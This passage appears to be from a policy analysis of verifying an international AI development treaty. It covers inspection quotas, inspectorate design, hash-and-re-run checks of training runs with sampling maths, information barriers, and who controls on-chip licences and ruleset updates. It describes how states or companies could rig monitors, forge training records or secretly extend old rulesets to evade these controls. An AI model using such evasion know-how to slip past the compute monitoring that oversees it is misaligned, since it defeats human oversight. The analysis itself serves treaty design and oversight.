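The chemical convention avoids most of this by giving the requesting state no say over the team and requiring the inspected state to raise any objections well in advance. If negotiators want both sides to have a say, the agency could name 15 suitable people and let each side strike out five. At least five would always remain, and a party that refused to strike anyone would lose its chance to do so. A party that kept the remaining people out would be refusing an inspection, which the council could treat as a violation.

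The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in a party's territory. This limit applies to the whole country, so it gives a single company little protection. If a rival could direct all 20 inspections at the same data centre, and each idled its 50,000 chips for three days, the company would lose $144 million at the rental price assumed earlier. The limit could also help a country that was cheating. A friendly state could propose 20 pointless inspections early in the year, and if the council approved them, the country would face no more challenge inspections until the next year unless the limit was changed.

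A simple majority of the council can change the limit of 20 inspections. This lets the council approve more inspections after the quota is used up, but it also means that the limit never restrains a hostile majority, because the same eight members who approve the twentieth inspection can allow a twenty-first. The limit would protect states better if changing it required two-thirds of the council, and if no requesting state could use more than, say, five of the 20. The council could keep a few inspections in reserve for evidence of an immediate danger.

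Finally, inspectors must take "absolute care" of sensitive information and pass on to the council only what is pertinent to the treaty. The article does not specify who decides what is pertinent, and the inspected state has no right to see the report first. A party that was cheating would argue that its job logs are not pertinent. An inspector who favoured a rival could argue, with some justification, that a company's training methods are pertinent, because the draft restricts some AI research as well as the scale of training.

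A report is also more likely to leak if more people read it. If each of the 15 council members has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 54 per cent. The inspectors should therefore send the council only a conclusion and a short statement of reasons, and keep the evidence where a few cleared reviewers can examine it if a member disputes the result.

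### One common inspectorate or rival national teams

States can also send their own officials instead of a common staff. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked that departing vehicles did not carry a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. New START, which expired in February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

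Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used national inspectors for 95 per cent of their mechanisms, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution for 47 per cent. These figures show what states chose, which isn't necessarily what worked best. A practical reason for the pattern is that if 40 states all inspected one another, each would have to inspect 39 others, which would require 1,560 separate inspection programmes.

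A government that sends its own inspectors can trust them not to favour the other side. The United States did not have to worry that its team at Votkinsk secretly served Moscow. But the two governments could still report different findings, with no neutral body to decide which was right. Each government also learns everything its own inspectors see. This was tolerable under the INF and START treaties because inspectors checked narrow questions about large objects, and the two sides had similar things to hide. Even so, they quarrelled in 1990 over an X-ray machine at Votkinsk, because the Soviets feared it would reveal too much about permitted missiles.

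AI inspectors would often have to ask broader questions. Under the coalition draft, inspectors of medium-sized training runs would check that developers use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. They could hardly do this without learning how each developer trains its models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and accept that risk to prevent something worse.

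The draft's parallel verification protects the United States and China well against bias in the common technical body. But both governments receive everything that body learns, so a secret could get out if either country's intelligence service failed to protect it or chose not to.

| System | Bias | Leaks | Small states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inspectorate | One captured staff can mislead every member | Rivals learn only what the staff report or leak | Receive findings they could not afford to produce |
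| Reciprocal national teams | Each side trusts its own team, but disputes have no referee | Each side's government learns whatever its team sees | Mostly excluded, unless they can pay for teams |
| Parallel verification in the coalition draft | The United States and China can check the common staff | Both governments learn what the common staff learn | Open to inspection, with no equal right to the evidence |

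Small states do worst under the parallel system. The United States and China could both learn about a South Korean developer's training methods, while South Korea would have no right to learn about theirs. Reciprocity would not protect South Korea, because it would have no inspectors in either country.

A common inspectorate could do most of the checking while the large powers kept their satellites and other national means of verification. The ISIA draft partly provides for this by forbidding parties to interfere with one another's national monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses of that kind, all in bilateral treaties. The inspectorate would also need to buy its own satellite pictures and keep its own analysts. Otherwise, small states would depend on the American or Chinese account of any site that the inspectors had not yet visited. At a data centre in a third country,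 American and Chinese officials could receive the inspectors' conclusion without joining the team, and could ask for a second inspection if they doubted it.

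## Proving compliance without showing secrets to the verifier

The inspection rules described so far let inspectors see some secrets and then restrict what they do with them. Even under managed access, which lets a company cover unrelated secrets, inspectors have to look at whatever stays uncovered. Computer security researchers have proposed another approach, in which the verifier (here the inspectorate) learns whether a developer followed a rule and as little else as possible. A corrupt inspector would then have little to sell. The coalition draft's duty to pass everything to both governments would also do less harm, because the technical body would know little beyond whether the developer complied.

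### What an inspection could expose

An inspector with free access to a data centre could learn a model's weights, the methods and data used to train it, what customers type into it, and whether military or intelligence agencies also use the data centre's chips. Some of these secrets belong to third parties. For instance, a law firm's questions to a chatbot could reveal its clients' affairs.

A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" carries only one bit of information. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could copy it by collecting verdicts. But one bit can still be valuable to a rival that writes the test. The rival might ask whether the model had trained on recordings of submarines, and 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

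The developer therefore needs some control over the test. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that the developer could confirm beforehand that the test outputs very little and cannot read individual weights. But a developer that can read every question can also prepare its model to pass. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led survey, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose making the testing machinery public and keeping the content of the tests secret. They also want researchers to develop ways of showing that a secret test has no hidden purpose, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

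The developer reveals some information whatever the verdict is, because it still has to declare its training runs. A verdict of "not compliant" also harms the developer's reputation before anyone has checked whether the equipment malfunctioned.

### A training run checked from start to finish

Suppose a treaty allows licensed training runs but forbids developers to train on the genomes of dangerous viruses. A company trains a model for 30 days on its 50,000 chips, and the inspectorate wants to know whether it obeyed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey possible methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The *Summary* from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two that work together: data centres log what their chips do, and somebody re-runs a fraction of that work on hardware that both sides trust.

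The company divides the run into 1,000 equal segments of about 43 minutes. At the end of each segment it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, together with the code and data that produced it. It then computes a hash of this record, a short string that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the record at all. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the record from the hash. The company immediately sends the hash to the inspectorate and keeps the record. Both sides have to trust the mathematics of the hash, but the inspectorate need not trust the company to leave the record alone. Any later change would show, although the hash does not prove that the record was true in the first place.

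The inspectorate also has to know that the 1,000 segments cover everything the chips did. Otherwise the company could keep an honest record of a harmless job while half its chips did something else. Power meters and network monitors would have to account for the chips' time. The inspectorate must trust these devices to measure correctly, and the company must trust them to transmit only their measurements.

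The two sides choose which segments to re-run only after the inspectorate holds all the hashes. If the company chose alone, it would pick harmless segments, and a bribed inspector would pick whichever ones the briber wanted. So each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of that number. Both then reveal their numbers, and a published formula turns the pair into a list of segments. Provided that neither side can back out after seeing the other's number, the list is random if either number was picked at random, so neither side has to trust the other.

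The company delivers the chosen records to a secure facility. In Baker and colleagues' version, people trusted by the company control the outer room. They check every cable, block radio signals and make sure that operators leave without storage devices. The inspectorate supplies, guards and operates the computers inside. The company relies on its own guards to prevent a leak, while the inspectorate relies on its own computers for a true answer. A guard might take a bribe, but the company already runs that risk in its own data centres. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together, where neither can see the data.

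The machines compute fresh hashes of the records and compare them with the hashes the inspectorate received during the run. Then they repeat the training from one checkpoint to see whether they reach the next. If they don't, the company did something other than what it recorded. A separate program searches the data for virus genomes. Experts from both sides can read the re-running program beforehand, so neither side has to trust a programmer's account of what it does. The company may have to accept that part of the search program is secret, as long as the company's guards limit what comes out.

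Re-running a computation can give slightly different numbers even when the developer is honest, because results depend on the type of chip and on small random variations in how chips work. The two sides must agree in advance how large a difference to ignore. In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but these methods have had little testing. A developer might also be able to construct a false record that passes the check. Additional tests could make this harder, though it isn't yet clear which would be enough.

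Finally, one word leaves the facility through a channel that the company's guards can read, and the operators destroy the copied records while the guards watch. A similar method already exists for customers who pay a company to adapt an AI model for them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the company sends the customer hashes of intermediate results during training. The company can later repeat parts of the training inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that outsiders cannot read. But a government is far more able than an ordinary company to break into a sealed processor.

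### How much of the run to repeat

Let *n* be the number of equal segments, *s* the share that the facility re-runs, and *v* the number in violation, either because the record is false or because the data are forbidden. Each of these *v* segments escapes the sample with probability 1 − *s*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore approximately

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵛ.

With *n* = 1,000, the results are as follows:

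| Segments in violation | 1% re-run | 5% re-run | 20% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling easily catches a company that cheated throughout the run, but it will probably miss a single bad segment. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten bad segments, the facility would have to re-run 26 per cent of the run. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say the scope of their methods includes a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A ban on virus genomes applies to all of the data, and the facility could search the whole recorded data set for them, since searching takes much less computing than training. But it would still rely on sampling to catch a false record.

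The formula assumes that the draw is random and happens after the company sends the hashes, that the record covers all the work the chips did, and that re-running a bad segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes a bad segment only half the time, the chance of catching a company with 50 bad segments at a 5 per cent sample falls from 92 to 72 per cent. The formula also treats the segments as independent, but the facility would not choose the same segment twice, so the true chance is very slightly higher. For ten bad segments and a 5 per cent sample, it is 40.3 per cent, compared with 40.1 per cent from the formula.

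Honest companies can fail too. If 50 segments are re-run and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing because of random variation, at least one will fail about 39 per cent of the time. A failed segment should therefore lead to a second run on other machines before anyone accuses the company. Tolerating larger differences would also reduce false alarms, but it would make cheating easier.

Re-running is also slow. The original run took 36 million chip-hours, so a 5 per cent sample takes 1.8 million. At two dollars per chip-hour this costs only $3.6 million, but a facility with 1,000 similar chips would need 75 days, and the company may have released the model by then.

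When a data centre produces an enormous number of small records, the inspectorate can learn a lot by checking a tiny share of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

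How much doubt a government should accept is a political judgement that no calculation can settle. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The two inspection numbers were judgements of this kind, as are the sampled share and the permitted difference between runs. Whoever sets the share and the permitted difference decides how easily a cheat escapes and how often an honest company fails, so the council should set both rather than leave them to the inspectorate's staff.

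### The least intrusive methods are the least ready

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies on people who look and ask questions, the second on records and calculations that outsiders can check, and the third on devices in or around the data centre. The worked example uses all three, since guards watch the facility, hashes make later changes to the record detectable, and meters account for the chips.

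Baker and colleagues divide the field more finely, into six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. The maturity ratings below are theirs, while the judgements about information and discretion follow from how each method works.

| Layer | What the inspectorate learns | What it has to decide | Claimed maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Little beyond a result, if the features work | Little, once somebody has fixed the test | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges |
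| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Little beyond a result, if separate secure chips analyse the data | How to treat mismatches | Serious engineering problems; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power or heat, combined with re-running | Physical readings and a result | How to read approximate measurements | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees report, ideally on agreed subjects | Whom to believe and what to pursue | Ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness |
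| Interviews with staff | Answers, including accidental disclosures | Whom to question and whether they are lying | Simple and with precedents, but of unclear effectiveness |
| National intelligence | What a government chooses to share | How far to rely on it | Established, but hard for third parties to check |

The methods that reveal least to the inspectorate and leave it the least discretion are also the furthest from being ready. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on the judgement and loyalty of its staff. Harack and colleagues think states could set up personnel-based methods comparatively quickly, but doubt that these methods are secure and reliable enough to support an agreement by themselves. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled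 weapons to remain limited even then.

The two reports differ somewhat over confidential computing, in which sealed processors work on data that the processors' owner cannot see. Harack and colleagues believe that an early rollout could cover an important portion of AI chips, because some leading chips already have the necessary features. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in the security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. If the features proved inadequate, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

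Commercial use is encouraging but doesn't settle this disagreement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a sealed environment and lets outsiders check which versions of the model and software Microsoft has approved. The service protects a customer from the company that operates the computers. Under a treaty, however, the company under inspection would own the chips, and its government might help it attack them.

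Cryptographic proofs would need no sealed processor. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, and an inspectorate that received such a proof would have almost nothing to leak or interpret. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, a service that answers a million questions a day would need about 3,500 machines just to produce proofs, and proving a whole training run would take far more computation.

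Anchuri and colleagues offer two methods that need less computation. In one, the developer commits to a record of the calculation and then reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. In the other, two competing computers do the same calculation. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which they differ by repeatedly halving the stretch in dispute, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, and then checks only that step. This could suit the United States and China well, because each could place its own machine in the secure facility, and the answer would be right as long as one of the two machines did the calculation correctly.

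Interest in these tools has grown faster than their development. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work. The exceptions they named were $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support such work.

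The ISIA draft leaves the choice of verification methods to the staff. Its Article VII, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, lists inspectors, cameras, power measurements, devices on chips, and the re-running of declared work at an ISIA facility. The drafters comment that verification should be secure and, where possible, narrow, but the article doesn't require this. It also doesn't let the company or its government guard the facility's exits, so the company would have to trust the inspectorate to keep its records secret.

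The same article gives the agency the much larger power to make the owner switch the chips off if it concludes that no current method can give sufficient assurance. The article sets no standard for "sufficient", so an official who disliked a company could do it great harm just by being hard to satisfy. The treaty should state the required chance of detection in advance, and let an owner insist on the least intrusive method that achieves it.

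### Who builds the verifying device

Whoever builds a monitor can rig it. The company will worry that a monitor built by the inspectorate contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspectorate will worry that one built by the company reports compliance regardless of what it measures.

Nuclear experts have worked on this problem since the 1990s. A warhead's radiation can show whether it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a full reading would also reveal details of its design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the reading out of sight, compares it with an agreed threshold, and shows inspectors only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such barriers between 1996 and 2002. Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began designing one together in 2007.

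The host must be sure that the device cannot reveal secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its readings are accurate. After the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not let inspectors take it home and open it, because it may still hold the reading. The inspectors therefore need to examine other devices of the same kind. Suppose the host delivers ten, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and four others to dismantle. If the host has rigged two of the ten, the chance that the inspectors use one and don't find the other is about 11 per cent. Rigging any other number lowers the host's chance of success, and if it rigs all ten, the inspectors are certain to find out. The calculation assumes that dismantling a device always exposes tampering. When the inspectors supply the devices, the host can use the same method to look for transmitters.

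Random selection cannot expose a flaw that both sides missed in the approved design, because every device will contain it. Open specifications help because they let experts from both governments, and from others, study the design for as long as they like. Keeping the device simple also helps. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a radiation detector built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. Experts can examine all of the processor's circuits, and its designers could hardly have planned to cheat a warhead inspection decades later.

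For AI monitors, Baker and colleagues recommend much the same precautions. All parties would use one simple, open design, perhaps developed jointly, and watch the devices being made. They would scan the finished devices, take some apart, and physically limit what each can send. Harack and colleagues add that sensors and network monitors don't need the most advanced chips, so rivals could make them together in older factories.

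The secure facility is harder, because it may need chips as advanced as the developer's to re-run training. Nobody can check the whole structure of such a chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The inspectorate could have the developer convert its code to run on chips from a supplier the inspectorate trusts. This would take time and might increase the differences between runs.

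Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway intended to avoid the need for any processor that both sides trust. All data entering or leaving a data centre must pass through the gateway, which computes hashes of the contents and sends only these to the inspectorate. A passive glass splitter on the line carrying the hashes gives the company a copy of the light signal, so the company can confirm that the line carries nothing else. The gateway also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites the parts of their labels where information could be hidden. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers this requires.

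The gateway is still only a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. Guards or cameras would still have to make sure that no other connection leaves the building. The gateway is meant to stop the company from secretly getting results out, but it can't stop a forbidden job from running. It would therefore help little if the danger came from using the model inside the data centre.

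The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Engineers from rival states have worked on a common device, but no arms control treaty has relied on an information barrier to verify warheads. Such a barrier also checks only one or two fixed properties of an object whose physics changes very little, whereas AI developers change their methods every few months. Both sides of an AI treaty would have to revise its tests often and examine each revision as carefully as the first version.

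### Relying on engineers instead of inspectors

Critics could fairly object that this equipment only moves trust from inspectors to the engineers who design it, the companies that supply its chips and other parts, and whoever writes the test and guards the site.

But engineers are easier to check than inspectors. An inspector works in private and may remember what he sees, while an engineer's design can be public, and hostile experts can spend a year looking for faults in it before it is used. Each side can also rely on its own people for the protection it cares about most, as the company does when its guards control the facility's exits. A single dishonest engineer can then defeat the arrangement only if both sides overlook his sabotage.

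Replacing inspectors with monitors also changes the pattern of failure. Suppose 20 inspectors each cover five of 100 sites, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. The expected number of compromised sites is five. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one site is compromised, but almost no chance that all of them are. Now suppose all 100 sites instead use one design of monitor, which has a 5 per cent chance of containing a disastrous flaw. The expected number is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every site is compromised and a 95 per cent chance that none are.

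The monitor is clearly better if the main danger is that a rival will steal one leading model, but worse if it is that a government will blind every monitor at once and then break the treaty. States could reduce that second danger by using two designs with different suppliers. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest running confidential computing and network monitoring in parallel, so that a weakness in one doesn't defeat the other.

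People also remain useful as a check on the machines. An expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the company requires several approvals and tests the chips for anomalies. Any of them could report sabotage if the treaty protected them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods. This check may weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

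Small states have the most reason to doubt the engineers. The United States and China can examine each other's devices, but a country without a chip industry has to trust them that a monitor in its data centre is harmless. Those two governments might agree to leave the same hidden access in every device. A treaty could let any host choose devices at random and send them to a laboratory in a country of its choice, paid for from the common budget. If a device costs $10,000 and its examination $200,000, 50 examinations a year would cost $10.5 million including the devices, about a tenth of what the OPCW spends annually.

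## Who may change the rules that AI chips enforce

A flexHEG device on each chip could stop a forbidden training run, whereas a monitor can only report it. With such devices, inspectors and council members would have less to decide, and more would depend on who can change the rules the devices enforce.

### The original aim: rules that need no inspectors

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a device would work. An AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor, and all data to or from the chip passes through this processor. To enforce a cap on training, each guarantee processor attaches a signed record to its chip's results, showing how much computing went into them. When chips combine their results, the processors add up the records and block any step that would take the total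 over the cap. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the device's secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. It is kept separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The idea came from David Dalrymple, one of the co-authors. He wanted many states to agree on a public ruleset, which the devices would enforce entirely on the chip. The devices would send no reports to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The ruleset would also restrict future rulesets, so that nobody could later add a duty to report. Such devices would prevent several harms that a treaty's administrators could do. Officials could not leak information they never received, and they could hardly single out a company without knowing which chips it owned.

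Dalrymple and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that key parts of this aim were probably infeasible, at least in early devices. Some rules depend on facts that no chip can measure. Searching a computer system for weaknesses requires much the same calculations whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, so somebody has to find out the user's purpose in another way. Many safety requirements are also too vague for a program to check. If a treaty includes rules like these, owners will have to share some information with an authority.

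The aim also depended on nearly flawless software and physical protection. Petrie and colleagues thought nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it was widely used, so early devices would need occasional inspections. Inspectors would then need a register of owners and locations, which would undo much of the privacy Dalrymple wanted.

Limiting future rules would be even harder. Engineers would have to define terms such as "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise one in any later update, then fix the definition in a part of the device that nobody could change. Even then, the states that set the rules might not agree to limit their own power. Some states might also see internationally imposed rules in their own chips as a violation of their sovereignty.

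Simpler versions do not exist yet either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates off-switches and enforced licences on chips as needing research and development. He rates shared cryptographic control of training runs lower, as "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely. States therefore have time to decide who should control the rules before any chips enforce them.

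### From proving compliance to asking permission

Petrie and colleagues treat automatic enforcement as only one way to use the devices. The mildest use is verification only, in which a device proves claims about its owner's work, such as that no training run exceeded the cap, but doesn't block anything. The owner always knows what the device is proving and can refuse to supply the proof. The treaty's administrators can't stop any chips this way, so they gain little power they could abuse. But the right to refuse offers less protection in practice, because a government can order a company to answer, and a state that refuses to answer another state will look guilty.

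An enforced ruleset gives the rule-makers much more power, but it normally applies to every device alike, so an official with a grudge against one company would have to write a rule that hurt its competitors too. This protection is only partial, because a rule that applies to everyone can still affect mainly one party. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of a ruleset that slows a type of chip or model used mainly in one state.

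Operating licences are the easiest of these tools to abuse. A licence is a signed permission for a particular device to run, usually for a limited time. The device stops if the authority doesn't renew the licence, so an official can shut down one company's chips without giving an order or writing a rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a version in which stakeholders approve or deny renewals according to the current level of risk, the user's legal status or compliance with safety rules. An official could cite the current level of risk to justify almost any refusal. In Ansari's version, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

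States may still want licences for some purposes. If a government reports that a shipment of chips has gone missing, its rivals will suspect that it has moved them to a secret data centre. The government could reassure them that the chips no longer work by showing that nobody has renewed the licences. Licences could also allow penalties milder than a complete shutdown. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for offering only all-or-nothing control, and argues for hardware that can limit AI work by degrees. With such hardware, an authority could respond to a late declaration by slowing a company's chips slightly instead of stopping them.

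| Use of the devices | What administrators could do to one company | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Demand proof, and treat a refusal as suspicious | The owner sees each question and can refuse to answer |
| Enforced ruleset | Write a rule that falls mainly on its chips or models | The rule binds every device, and several states must sign it |
| Operating licences | Let its licences lapse | Other authorities may be able to issue a licence |

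How well the last of these restraints works depends on how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose five governments can sign licences. If a device needs only one signature, a company's chips keep working unless all five governments refuse. If it needs all five, any one government can stop the chips of that company, or of the whole industry, by refusing to sign, even though requiring every government's consent sounds more cooperative.

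Accepting any one signature protects owners much better, but it does little to restrain the five governments, since each can license its own developers. A treaty could use both rules, requiring all five signatures for an exceptionally large training run, where a mistaken approval might be irreversible, and accepting any one for ordinary work, where the main danger is a malicious refusal.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a milder alternative, in which owners commit their own devices to a ruleset for a fixed period. Owners can't revoke the commitment early, and others can verify it. Two rival states could take turns, each binding a small share of its chips and waiting for the other to do the same. If each side also promises to renew well before its commitment runs out, a failure to renew gives the other some warning. No outside body can add rules, so the arrangement avoids most of the abuses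 of an enforced ruleset. But it binds only those who volunteer, and any of them can leave when the period ends.

### Whoever holds the keys is the government

Proposals for off-switches are much more common than plans for controlling them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying an international AI agreement. By its count, four include kill switches and three include time-limited licences. One includes both, so six of the eight would give somebody a way to stop chips that their owners had already bought. The paper assesses only the technical feasibility of such measures, and leaves out questions of sovereignty and institutional design.

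*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would block essential operations unless it found an up-to-date authorisation. It also mentions that using a chip could require cryptographic approval from several parties. The security blocks would enforce whatever those parties decided, so the choice of parties matters at least as much as the circuit design.

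*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority, whatever a charter calls them. The holder could be a regulator, an independent escrow agent or a group of representatives who must sign together. The design also builds into the hardware a maximum that no licence can exceed. This would stop a corrupt key holder from granting an ally unlimited computing, but not from refusing an enemy a licence.

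Ansari writes that any plan for shared control would have to settle who chooses the signatories, how they store their keys, and what happens if one doesn't respond because of a coup, a cyberattack or a deliberate delay. He notes that people have proposed spreading the power to disable chips among several independent jurisdictions, but nobody has worked out the details. He expects that many states would not accept the leverage a single party would have if it held this power alone. The IAEA is of little help as a precedent, because it has never been able to switch off a member's reactor remotely.

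### What each part of an update prevents

Aarne and Petrie's procedure for changing a ruleset comes closest to a detailed plan. The approvers could be, for example, the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states. The chip's manufacturer builds their public keys into each device, which then accepts a new ruleset only if all of them have signed it. Each ruleset also expires after a set period, such as three months. The device then locks down unless the owner has installed a new version or some of the approvers, perhaps a majority, have signed an extension of the current one.

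Because every approver must sign a rule change, the United States and the bloc cannot impose a rule that slows Chinese chips, just as neither council member in the coalition draft can outvote the other. But signatures don't make chip owners install the new rules. If updates were voluntary, a company could keep an old ruleset that suited it. A state might also delay installing stricter rules after its rivals had installed them, so that for a while only its own developers could do what those rules prohibit.

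The lifetime prevents this by forcing every owner to update, though only after a delay. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that owners whose permission lasts three months can ignore a new rule for that long. The delay could matter a great deal if the new rule fixes a fault that left some training uncounted. At the speed assumed earlier, the 50,000-chip data centre could do about 15 times as much computing in a week as either treaty draft allows in a training run, and about 190 times as much in 90 days. However, a shorter lifetime means more work for honest owners and gives the approvers less time to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, when faults are most likely, and longer periods once the software has proved stable.

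The ruleset's limited lifetime also creates a new danger, because an approver can stop everyone's chips by doing nothing. If it refuses to sign the next ruleset and nobody can extend the current one, every device locks down, which would cost the data centre with 50,000 chips $2.4 million a day. The approver could demand trade concessions or a share of the leading companies' models in return for its signature. A state with few chips of its own would lose the least by carrying out this threat.

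Extensions are supposed to prevent such blackmail. If one signature is enough to extend the current ruleset, any approver can keep the world's chips running while the others argue. But an approver could also use extensions to cheat. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter ruleset, and China then secretly signs an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there would go on enforcing the old rules, because they would have no way to detect that a newer ruleset existed.

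Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder and blackmail easier. Let *n* be the number of approvers and *e* the number of signatures needed to extend a ruleset. Then *e* approvers acting together can secretly keep old rules alive, and *n* − *e* + 1 can force a lockdown by refusing. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five approvers, the choices include the following:

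| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who could keep old rules alive | Approvers who could force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5, so it could not be secret | 1 |

Requiring approval from a majority seems the best compromise when there are five approvers. It works less well with three, because any two could force concessions from the third or extend the old rules without telling it.

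Other safeguards can make secret extensions easier to detect. Chips could prove to outsiders which ruleset they are running and block any return to an earlier one, though a government could still claim to have lost the chips it didn't want to show. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can sign two conflicting versions in secret. Without such a device, an approver has no simple way to prove that it did not sign something. Aarne and Petrie leave the details for further research.

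Some people might welcome a veto that could stop everything. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that AI development should continue only while every major party consents, because it affects all of humanity. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research, while chips that run existing models for hospitals or banks kept working under simpler rules. Blackmail would then be much less harmful to the public, but developers would still be exposed to it, and the approvers would have to agree on which chips were for research.

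### All the approvers, or seven of ten

A group of states could instead let *k* of *n* votes change the ruleset. A bloc can then stop a change only if the remaining votes fall short of *k*, which means it needs at least

*n* − *k* + 1

votes. Aarne and Petrie write *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, three votes can't block a change, because the other seven are enough to pass it. Four votes can, because only six remain. The difference matters in negotiations, since a state that accepted three votes in the belief that it had a veto would find that it had none.

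The United States and China would presumably both insist on being able to block changes. Under a threshold of seven, each would need four of the ten votes to do so, leaving two for the rest of the world. Together the two countries would have eight votes, enough to pass any rule on their own. Under a threshold of nine, each would need only two votes to block a change, leaving six for other states. But any two of those six votes could also block a change, so the arrangement would be almost as rigid as unanimity.

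Aarne and Petrie focus on unanimity because they expect major states to demand some form of veto. They acknowledge that under unanimity, new restrictions pass only if every approver thinks the danger justifies them, so the most risk-tolerant approver decides how strict the rules can be. Suppose five approvers consider limiting training runs, and the strictest caps they would accept are 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Under unanimity, the strictest cap that can pass is 10²⁶. If four votes are enough, it is 10²⁵, and if three are enough, it is 10²⁴. Adding approvers makes strict rules harder to pass, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high tolerance for risk.

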